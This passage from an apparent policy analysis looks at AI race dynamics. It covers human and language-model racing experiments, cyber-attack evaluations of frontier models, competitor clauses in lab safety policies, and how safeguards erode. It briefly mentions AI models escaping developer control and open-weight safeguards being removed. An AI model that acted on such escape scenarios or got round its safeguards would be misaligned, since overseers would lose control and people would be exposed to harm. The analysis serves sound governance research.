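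The researchers also did not control the rivals' moves. A player's own earlier moves may have prompted the rival's Unsafe move, so the coefficient measures an association. A cleaner test would have a computer play the rival and choose some of its moves at random.

### Being ahead or behind

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the coefficient for a player's lead was −0.296, so being one step further ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26%. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time in a level race would do so about 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and leaving out each player's first-round choice raised the p-value to 0.113.

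The pattern also depends on what happened in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients gives the following:

| Previous round | Effect of one more step of lead on the odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 26% lower |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 19% higher |
| Both Unsafe | 23% higher |

Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. One likely reason is that people who often choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so and then keep choosing it. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position across all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

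The idea that people take risks to catch up has other support. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win. But their own regressions support the claim in their paper's title only for players who had just been careful.

### From a £2 prize to a ministry

The third premise is about reacting to a rival's capability. The closest the experiment came to news of a rival's stronger model was seeing that one was behind, and the effect of that was less certain than the effect of the rival's conduct. For the invented ministry, hearing in February that the rival laboratory has caught up would be news about capability, while hearing that it has dropped its safety tests would be news about conduct.

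The players also had accurate information about each other, so the experiment can't show how people respond to exaggerated claims.

Participants received only £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of at most £5. Some may have taken risks with a £2 prize that they would not take with a company or a power grid. But a larger prize could also make losing harder to accept, so it's not clear whether higher stakes would make them gamble more or less.

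The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could harm both sides and many bystanders. People might take more care if their choices endangered others, or less if others shared the harm. Losers were also spared setbacks, so a player who was behind could choose Unsafe and face no added penalty if they still lost. A ministry that gives its analysts a badly tested tool has to deal with the faults even if its rival finished first.

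The players were also individuals, with two minutes for each decision and nobody to consult. Organisations have written rules, lawyers and safety staff, which could slow a reckless reply. A minister who wanted to cut four months of tests to one, for example, would probably have to overrule someone. But organisations also have investors and ambitious managers, and the experiment had no equivalent of either. It supports the claim that unsafe conduct can spread between competitors, though it is poor evidence of how often this happens among laboratories or states.

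### Language models in the same race

A month later, a team that included both researchers had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game, each against a copy of itself (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). The team compared 60 sequences of moves from each model with 340 from the human experiment, and looked at which facts about the race best predicted each player's choices.

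| Players | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 | Best predictor of later choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race, but very weakly |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Risk cap |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stood out |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% | Risk cap for two, rival's last move for one |

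GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people but did not respond to its rival as they did. People also differed far more from one another than copies of most models did. Pham and colleagues sorted all the sequences into 11 common patterns. The human players produced all 11, while nearly all of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two.

Several models responded to the risk cap much more strongly than people did. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time under the 10% cap and 54% of the time under the 90% cap. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe under the lowest cap and almost never under the highest, which is close to the best policy against an identical rival in the table of expected earnings. But it played only against a copy of itself, so it almost never faced an Unsafe rival when the risk was high, and its good record there doesn't show how it would react to one.

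It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. When the researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17%. The seven models in the comparison may do better, but a sensible-looking move does not prove that a model has followed the race.

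Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five players, using only the two small OpenAI models. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Risk-taking did not rise steadily with the number of competitors. The team had no matching two-player races, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the effect of extra rivals can't be isolated from these results.

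With no personality added to its instructions, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind in these larger races. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time when last and 20% when leading. When its instructions described an executive who liked risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). The researchers suspect that those leaders were ahead because they had played Unsafe often, a difficulty that also affects the human data.

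### The simulation games of 2020 to 2024

Role-playing games are an older and looser kind of evidence, but their players at least act for governments and companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) is a retrospective by three organisers on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they helped design. Four teams usually played the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. They could negotiate, spy, attack and develop AI in secret. In the game, the most advanced systems transformed society as deeply as farming or the steam engine had.

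No team delayed the release of such a system because of an immediate safety concern, even though the organisers explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, but at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret. Pausing earlier, before anyone had built the most advanced systems, often led to a better outcome.

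If real governments behaved like this, falling behind could lead to something much worse than shorter safety tests. But the findings rest largely on the memories of three people who had designed the game, decided the outcomes of many of the players' moves, and helped write the paper. They had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wanted the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and many of the players already worked or were training in AI. A player who attacks a rival in the last turn doesn't have to live with the war that follows. The games can suggest what might go wrong, but they can't show how likely it is.

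### Would a rule fixed in advance help?

A player who had promised to play Safe throughout could not answer an Unsafe move with another, so recklessness would not spread from the rival to that player. But the rival could still exploit the promise. In a nine-round race under the 90% cap, a rival that chooses Unsafe once and Safe otherwise finishes half a step ahead with only a 10% risk of a setback. It can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if both had stayed Safe, while the player who kept the promise gets about 9.

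Such a race would still be much safer than the ones people played, since 17 of its 18 moves would be Safe, but the careful player would lose the prize. Almost all of that player's loss comes from the prize going only to the winner. Without such a prize, the careful player would lose only 0.4 units from the rival's one Unsafe move. The ministry's analysts are not competing for a prize of that kind.

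Another fixed rule is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. In Fernández Domingos and Han's simplified model, which had four possible strategies, this was the only stable choice under the 90% cap, and always playing Safe was never stable. This counts against keeping to one's own programme in a dangerous race that only one side can win, since copying a rival is a reaction. But the model is a weak guide to behaviour, because it matched the human data best when its players were given a good deal of randomness. The game also offered only two moves, so a player could respond to a reckless rival only by being reckless too, whereas a ministry could keep its own tests and strengthen its defences.

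The experiment did not include a safety rule fixed in advance, and Fernández Domingos and Han leave such commitments to future work. The nearest evidence comes from the language models. In the larger races, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 84% of the time when leading and 87% when last. With instructions that described a cautious executive, it chose Unsafe at most about 3% of the time in any position. These instructions were set before the race and nearly eliminated the model's risky choices. But the model received them again every round, while a minister reads a safety rule once and may face months of pressure to drop it.

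In a direct test, one player in each pair could make a binding promise before the first round, and only some of the rivals, chosen at random, would see it. If those rivals played Safe more often than the others, the promise would have made the race safer by restraining rivals as well as the person who made it. If they used their one Unsafe move to win, the promise would have protected everyone except the person who made it.

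## When a rival's capability does call for a response

The fourth premise in the case for keeping to one's own programme is that no decisive advantage or immediate threat is at stake. To establish this, a ministry has to estimate how likely the threat is, how much a response would help and what harm the response could do, which it can't do by reading a rival's test scores.

### A rule for deciding

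The ministry should respond if

p × L > C + R.

Here p is the probability that the rival's capability is real and usable against the ministry. L is the loss the response would prevent in that case, and C is the response's cost. R is the average loss the response adds by provoking the rival or weakening safety.

Suppose the minister is considering a rushed programme to match the rival laboratory's model. In this invented example, the programme would cost $6 million, add $8 million of risk and avert a loss of $30 million if the threat is real. After the February announcement, the ministry puts the probability that the threat is real at one third. The programme would then avert $10 million of losses on average, which is less than the $14 million of cost and added risk, so the ministry should keep to its own programme. If an independent test raises the probability to 82%, the average loss averted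 rises to $24.6 million and the ministry should go ahead with the rushed programme. It breaks even at a probability of about 47%.

Suppose that emergency patching would also cost $6 million and avert the same loss, but would add no risk. It would be worth doing as soon as the rival makes its announcement, because the expected saving of $10 million exceeds the $6 million cost. Patching breaks even at a probability of 20%, which was the ministry's estimate in January.

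A capability can be real without being usable against the ministry. Suppose the test makes it 82% likely that the model is as good as its developer claims, but even then there is only a 50% chance that it could get into the ministry's networks. Then p is 41%, and the expected benefit of the rushed programme is $12.3 million, which is again less than its $14 million cost.

L is also easy to overstate. An attack on the power grid might cost billions, but building a larger model at home wouldn't prevent it if the substations still ran old software, so L for that response is close to zero however bad the attack would be.

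R is the hardest to estimate, and a minister who wants to react can make many programmes pass by setting R to zero. The ministry could guard against this by recording its estimate before it sees the rival's results.

### Why defences face a lower bar

Defences usually add less risk than an attempt to match the rival's model, and they work against other attackers too. Suppose there is a 25% chance that criminals will get a similar model, whatever the rival laboratory has achieved. The chance that the rival, the criminals or both can attack the ministry is then 50%, and patching averts $15 million in losses on average. The rushed programme does not protect against the criminals, so it still averts only $10 million on average.

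This lower bar does not apply to everything governments call defence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a worry that AI could help a state build an impenetrable missile defence. That would take away a rival's nuclear deterrent, so R would be enormous. Even patching adds a little risk, since a hurried update can break a working system, but the ministry can reduce this by testing the update on a few computers first.

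### What tests of Claude Mythos Preview found

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too powerful for general release. The company reported that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. On one standard task, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, whereas Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts, according to Data Protection Report's *When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026). These abilities were a by-product of general improvements in reasoning and programming, so other laboratories pursuing the same improvements could expect to get them too.

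These were a developer's claims about its own model, but independent tests broadly supported them. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It did so in three of ten attempts.

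The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version finished the simulated 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which the first version had never finished, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. A ministry that watched only for announcements of new models would have missed the improvement in Mythos Preview.

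The tests are weaker evidence of what the model could do to a particular target. As in the later test of Kimi K3, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers gave the model access to it at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The value of p therefore depends partly on the target, and a hospital with old software should use a higher figure than a bank that monitors its network constantly.

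The capability also spread. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had finished the 32-step attack, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. The open-weight Kimi K3 had finished it in one of ten. UK AISI and CAISI noted that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Even if they had, users could have removed them because the model is open-weight.

### How governments responded

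Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve called the heads of major banks to an emergency meeting the day after the announcement. Data Protection Report estimated that equivalent capability would probably appear elsewhere in 6 to 24 months, and warned that restricted access mostly helps organisations that already have strong security.

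In June, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of American civilian agencies, shortened their deadlines for fixing software flaws. Agencies now have three calendar days to fix the most serious flaws, disable the software or take it off the internet, according to iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*. A CISA official explained that defenders could not spend weeks patching systems that AI can attack in large numbers without human help. CyberScoop reported that the directive also reflected an executive order on AI that President Trump had signed the week before. Private companies don't have to follow the directive, though CISA encourages them to.

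The same month, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. The alliance called for a response from the whole of society, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now'*.

American agencies were reacting to a model built by an American company, not to a Chinese announcement. According to MeriTalk, a Pentagon official said in May that the United States had a strategic advantage because its companies led in frontier AI, while a White House official warned that adversaries could eventually use similar models. They wanted stronger defences even though their own side was ahead. China also had reason to patch its systems against the same American models, and its minister of state security later warned about Mythos too. A three-day deadline would make as much sense if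 a French laboratory had built the models.

Opinions differ on how much patching can achieve. War on the Rocks' *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* argues that defensive AI cannot close the gap in time, because Mythos gives almost anyone abilities that only the strongest states used to have. MeriTalk also reported that an executive at Rubrik, the data-recovery company that hosted the event where both American officials spoke, warned that even fully patched organisations would not be safe and should prepare to recover from attacks. By contrast, Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that experts think familiar security measures can largely control the danger. The White House official similarly said that attackers still have to get into a network first, which the simulated attacks don't test because they start inside the network. If patching alone would prevent only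 part of the damage, patching's L is smaller and a ministry should consider backups as well, but neither response requires it to train a larger model.

Defenders can use such models too. In *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?*, Eoyang, a former Pentagon cyber official, writes that a company could use one to search a Chinese router for hidden back doors, just as it could search an American or European one. She concludes that broad import bans based on a product's origin may no longer make sense. The newsletter's editor cautioned that next year's model might create flaws that this year's can't find. Defenders therefore need a model roughly as good as the attackers'. This is the best reason for a ministry to want a better model in response to a rival's, though it would be enough to buy access to one rather than build it.

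Many of these defences were overdue before Mythos. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, describe how China has spent a decade planting malware in American water, power and transport systems. They want to make software companies liable for insecure products and set minimum security standards for critical industries. These measures add little risk. They also want more offensive operations against Chinese hackers, which need a stronger justification because China might retaliate.

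### How a small lead could become decisive

The capabilities discussed so far can do serious damage but do not give their holder lasting dominance. The argument that a model could give lasting dominance usually depends on AI speeding up AI research. A developer with a slightly better model would then improve it faster, use the improved model to do still more research, and pull away from its rivals.

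Whether this happens depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose AI does all the research, so doubling its capability doubles its research speed. The leader's next doubling takes 12 months, and a follower is always six months behind.

| Research needed for each doubling | Time each doubling takes | Leader's capability relative to the follower's now | After two doublings | After four doublings |
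|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | Half as long as the last | 1.25 times | 2 times | 5 times |
| Twice as much as for the last | The same as the last | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Four times as much as for the last | Twice as long as the last | 2 times | 1.14 times | 1.03 times |

In the first row, four doublings take less than two years and turn a small lead into a very large one. If this pattern continued, capability would become infinite after 24 months, which is impossible, so something would have to slow the growth. The argument for a decisive advantage holds only if the slowdown comes after the leader has become dominant. In the last row, the leader's advantage almost disappears.

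The follower is six months behind in every row, but those six months can become a much larger difference in capability. A constant model gap in months therefore doesn't show whether a lead is compounding.

There is some evidence that progress is speeding up. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. But AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Its longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more, so the newest models are at the limit of what it can measure.

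The same analysis includes evidence of steadier growth. METR, a non-profit, measures how long a software task AI can complete. Its results imply that this length has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months if Mythos Preview is included. That is fast, but it looks more like the second row than the first. Developers have also been spending more on chips and staff, which could shorten doubling times even if AI contributed nothing to research.

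Tests in which AI does AI research provide more direct evidence. Rendall and colleagues think we may already be in the early stages of a feedback loop, because AI agents now play a crucial role in programming AI systems. They cite *PostTrainBench* (2026), in which Rank and colleagues gave AI agents ten hours on one chip to turn raw language models into useful ones. The best agent's models averaged about 23% on the tests, against 51% for the original developers' versions, though agents did better than the developers on some narrow tasks. Newer agents may have narrowed the gap since March, but training a small model is only part of building a better frontier model.

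Sceptics such as the philosopher David Thorstad argue that good ideas get harder to find, as in the lower rows of the table. A laboratory also needs chips and time to run experiments, and a cleverer researcher still has to wait for the results. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study how society should prepare for rapid AI progress, think a century's worth of technological progress will probably happen in a decade if developers keep scaling up AI. The evidence so far supports the view that AI contributes a lot to research, but it doesn't settle whether each doubling will take less time than the last.

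### Would racing secure the advantage?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing would not be in a state's interest even if AI became extremely powerful. They identify four assumptions behind the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI): that it is feasible soon, that controlling it first gives a decisive advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets this advantage, and that rivals are racing or soon will be. Both also co-wrote the paper by Rendall and colleagues, which applies similar arguments to the United States and China, so the two papers are not independent.

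Both papers largely accept that AGI could come soon. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade. If AGI were much further away, there would be little reason to hurry.

The decisive advantage is more doubtful in the papers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI may improve in steps too small for the leader to dominate a rival one step behind. Rivals could also copy or steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and stopping theft by a determined state would take level five. In the first row of the table, a thief who took the leader's model after the fourth doubling would erase a fivefold lead at once. Rivals could even sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

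A supporter of racing can reply that compounding could turn a one-step lead into a lead of many steps before anyone else catches up. The leader's AI might also find and fix the weaknesses that thieves would use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that their objections are not conclusive, but add that the faster AI improves, the more likely its developers are to lose control of it. If they lost control, no state would have the advantage, including the one that won the race.

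The third assumption is that it matters greatly who wins. Supporters of racing fear that an authoritarian state could use AGI to rule permanently, with surveillance and propaganda that nobody could resist. Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable, but they answer that an American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States, and that it would not matter who had built an AI that escaped human control. The strongest reply is that if China is going to build such an AI anyway, an American one with some precautions may be better than a Chinese one with fewer.

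That reply depends on the fourth assumption, that the rival is racing. Writing in 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw little sign of this, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries and many developers published their models' parameters. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips to China, which a country in an all-out race would not do. They warn that talk of a race could push China into one. However, a secret project would leave few public signs, and Xi has called for China to achieve superiority in AI. The evidence that China is not racing openly is therefore stronger than the evidence that it never will race.

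### What the payoffs imply

In the last of the tables Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to summarise their case, two states get 5 each if neither races and 1 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let q be the probability that the rival races. A state that holds back can expect 5(1 − q), and one that races can expect 3(1 − q) + q, so holding back is better if q is below two thirds. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the two-thirds threshold is only an illustration.

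Their case depends heavily on the last change they make to the payoffs. Before that change, two states that hold back get 3 each, the same as a state that races alone, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But a state still does equally well by racing if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so racing makes sense unless the state is sure of its rival. Holding back becomes attractive only when they raise the payoff for both holding back from 3 to 5, to reflect benefits of cooperation and deterrence that one state cannot secure alone.

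They take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to. The answer depends on whether a disaster would be worse than defeat. If two racing states got −1 each instead of 1, a state facing a rival that was sure to race would do better to hold back and get 0. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a state with these payoffs has low enmity.

### Could a lead be spent on safety?

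The most attractive argument for racing is that the winner could use its lead to make AI safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and then, if necessary, give up part of it to do more safety work. His argument agrees with the formal models in which a larger gap lets the leader take more precautions.

The plan would work only if the leader slowed down when the time came. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has promised AI dominance but shown little concern about whether an AI far more capable than people would pursue the goals its makers intended. China would also have to let the United States get that far ahead without attacking first.

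Racing may also use up the time the lead is supposed to provide. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, racing makes AI improve twice as fast, so researchers have half as long to study each level of capability before the next one arrives. Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that such models could do some of the safety research. This is a good reason to want capable models, but not to shorten the time for studying each one. Better models can't do much to speed up a treaty or a new law, and a test that reveals a dangerous fault is of little use if the developer feels unable to stop.

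A state that fears a rival's lead could try to slow the rival down. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter one another from building superintelligent AI by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close, with missile strikes as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such deterrence might buy time. But it could fail if one side did not believe the threat, or if a state bombed a data centre because it wrongly thought a dangerous model was inside. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would risk nuclear war over what still looks like a harmless research project, unless an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) was plainly under way.

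### When the possible loss is enormous

A decisive advantage would make L very large, but it would not justify just any response, because R must include the enormous loss that racing can cause.

Suppose lasting domination by a rival would do a country 1,000 units of harm, and there is a 10% chance of it. If racing would halve that chance, it would avert 50 units of harm on average. Suppose racing would also do 6 units of harm itself. It then does more good than harm only if it adds less than 4.4 percentage points to the chance of a disaster as bad as domination. If the disaster would be ten times as bad, the limit is 0.44 points.

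Nobody can measure such small changes in risk. A government that is confident it should race because the stakes are so high has probably counted those stakes on only one side. The rule is clearer for measures that add little risk. For example, a government can protect its power grid and require laboratories to guard their models against theft without first deciding whether a decisive advantage is possible.

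### Conditions for a response

A government that cannot estimate R can still check several conditions that affect the result. No single condition is enough to justify a response. For example, a rival might have a large, lasting lead in translating documents, and the ministry would still have no reason to change its plans.

| Condition | Favours keeping to the programme | Favours a response |
|---|---|---|
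| Size and durability of the lead | The lead is a few months and others keep catching up | The lead is growing in capability, or a short lead would be enough to do lasting harm |
| Time needed to respond | The ministry could still act after independent tests | Waiting for tests would leave too little time |
| Quality of evidence | Only the developer's own claims and scores | Independent tests on relevant tasks, or real attacks |
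| Defensive options | Existing defences already cover the threat, or the only available response is to race | Patching, backups or access controls would prevent much of the loss with little added risk |
| Access to equivalent models | Defenders can already use a similar model to find the same flaws | Attackers have such a model and defenders do not |

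## Whether a rival's release should change safety rules and release dates

A ministry can respond to a rival's dangerous model by improving its defences. A company that builds frontier models can do the same, but it can also relax the safety rules for its own models. Several companies have said in advance when they might do so, in provisions called *competitor clauses*, which let a developer change its safeguards or commitments because of what other developers do.

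### What three safety policies allow

OpenAI published the current version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and has revised it four times since, most recently in July with version 3.4. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April.

| Policy | What a rival must do | What may then change | What the company must disclose |
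|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Develop or release a model with dangerous abilities, without comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires in that area | That it is making the change, and evidence that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic | Pose similar risks with its own models | Whether Anthropic goes ahead although the risk across the industry is high | How rivals compare, how much this counted, the benefits of going ahead, and its efforts to get regulation |
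| Google | Offer a similarly capable public model with weaker safeguards or security | The safeguards and security Google accepts as sufficient | Its rules on accepting risk require no separate announcement |

OpenAI's clause applies to models that reach its "High" or "Critical" level in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It may then adjust its safeguards only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it says publicly that it is making the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the line "we may adjust our requirements" in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the clause, but the same conditions come straight after that line.

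But OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether the safeguards for each release are good enough, and one factor is the risk that other companies' models already create. The three conditions apply only to the clause, so a rival's model could affect this judgement without any public acknowledgement. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the framework requires, encourages or merely allows. If the paper is right that the framework guarantees no safety practices, OpenAI may not need the clause.

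The clause may also change soon. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had expected to update it before any of its models reached the Critical level. However, on 1 September it used the existing framework to judge GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks, as described in its *Path to Astra*. In November, OpenAI published new safeguards for research, internal use and public release, including training without internet access, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

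Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company used to promise to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it will keep its present protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, but it doesn't promise to meet the stricter industry-wide standards alone.

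Three of Anthropic's commitments depend on competitors, and all of them call for more caution. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay its models until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all its relevant competitors can already make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary. If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. The February version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.0, already contained these commitments, and in April Anthropic added that it might also pause in other situations.

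The first two commitments cover only models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or that dramatically speed up AI progress. The first also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. An exaggerated announcement from a rival could therefore end a delay if Anthropic believed it.

Anthropic does not promise to delay if competitors are close and careless. It may argue that its models add little to the risk that others will create anyway, but it must then publish the comparison. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the decision. OpenAI's clause has no equivalent requirement, and its leadership makes the final decision.

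Google may take rivals' models into account in some of its safety decisions, not only under a special clause. When it judges whether people could misuse a model, it may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected. It may also accept weaker security against theft if other developers protect similar models no better. But Google doesn't list rivals' models among the things to consider when it assesses the danger that a model will act against its developers' intentions.

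### The marginal-risk argument

These clauses rest on the *marginal-risk argument*. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, people who want to do harm can use that one. A company that keeps its own safeguards then prevents little harm but still pays for them. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Safeguards can also drive away well-intentioned users. During an attempted hack against it, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model because the guardrails on American tools hindered it.

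Suppose 1,000 criminals want help with a cyberattack. Without safeguards, the home company's model would let 10% of them succeed, but its safeguards stop them all. If everyone can use a rival's equally capable model that has no safeguards, 100 attacks succeed anyway, and the home company would add none by dropping its own safeguards.

The result changes if the rival's model is less capable. If only 5% succeed with it, there are 50 successful attacks, and the home company would add another 50 by dropping its safeguards. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on general tests but was much worse at cyberattacks, so a company that used its general score to justify weaker cyber safeguards would be making a serious mistake.

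OpenAI is right to compare models within one area of danger, but its levels are broad. A rival's model that has barely reached High could satisfy the first part of the clause even if OpenAI's own model is Critical. OpenAI would then have to rely on the condition about overall risk to rule out the change.

The criminals also need access to the rival's model. If only 400 of them have it, and 5% of those succeed, there are 20 attacks. The home company would raise the number to 100 by dropping its safeguards. But open-weight models can spread quickly, because hosting companies can offer them to people who lack the chips to run them, as happened with K3.

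A second model can add harm even when it has the same capability and reach as the first. If each criminal tries both models, and the models fail for unrelated reasons, 19% of the criminals succeed instead of 10%. Dropping the safeguards would then add 90 attacks. It would add none if both models succeeded and failed with the same criminals. The company therefore needs to know how similar the models' abilities are, as well as how strong they are overall.

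The argument is weakest for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. If the rival's model and the home company's each have a 2% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is almost 4%. The rival's carelessness doesn't make the home company's model safer, so Google has a good reason to leave rivals out of that part of its assessment.

The same applies to the invented ministry's four months of tests, which protect its analysts from the tool's faults. If the rival's armed forces start using an untested tool in February, a false warning from the ministry's own tool will do as much damage as before.

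The company also has to judge all this correctly while it is losing customers. Suppose the question comes up for ten rival models in a year, and two of them are dangerous and unprotected enough to justify relaxing the company's own safeguards. Under pressure, the company might recognise both but wrongly put three of the other eight in the same group. It would then relax its safeguards five times, three of them mistakenly. Independent tests of the rival's model would help, as would giving the decision to people who don't gain from a faster release.

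The marginal-risk argument is therefore sound only in a narrow set of cases. It is strongest when the rival has released an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability, almost anyone can run that model, and independent testers have examined it. Even then, the argument justifies relaxing only the safeguards against that ability.

### How small relaxations add up

Two careful developers can each follow a sensible-looking rule and still end up with much weaker safeguards than either wanted.

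Suppose companies A and B each block 95% of dangerous requests. Each is willing to relax its safeguards as long as it stays one percentage point more protective than the other. But each underestimates the other's safeguards by three points, because it knows about all of its own protections and can't see everything its rival does. Company A thinks B blocks 92%, so it lowers its own level to 93%. B then thinks A blocks 90% and lowers its level to 91%. If they continue to take turns, this happens:

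| Round | A blocks | B blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 93% | 91% |
| 2 | 89% | 87% |
| 3 | 85% | 83% |
| 4 | 81% | 79% |
| 5 | 77% | 75% |

After five rounds, about a quarter of dangerous requests get through, up from one in twenty at the start. Neither company has lowered its level by more than four points at once, and each believes it has always been the more careful of the two.

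Both conditions OpenAI wrote to prevent a race to the bottom can fail in this way. A company can believe it is still more protective than its rival and be wrong about the rival. It can also decide each time that a four-point change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, even though the changes add up to about 20 points.

The rule each company follows is:

new level = rival's true level − error + margin

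Protection levels fall whenever a company underestimates its rival's protection by more than the margin by which it wants to exceed it. If independent testers reduced the underestimate to half a point, A would think that B blocked 94.5%. To stay one point ahead, A would need to block 95.5%, so it could not relax its safeguards.

The condition that OpenAI share evidence for its claim to be more protective is therefore somewhat useful, but the evidence helps only if rivals share theirs too. OpenAI acknowledges in its essay of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, that developers now make safety decisions without knowing what standards their rivals apply.

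A fixed minimum would also stop the decline. If both companies had promised never to block less than 90% of dangerous requests, at most one in ten would get through, however badly they misjudged each other. Alternatively, each could compare every change with its original blocking rate instead of its latest one. With either solution, each company would keep partly to its own programme but could still react to its rival.

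Reacting to a rival can also raise standards. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards, so an improvement at one company could lead to another elsewhere. But the promise does not necessarily require Anthropic to delay a model until it succeeds.

### The case for staying at the frontier

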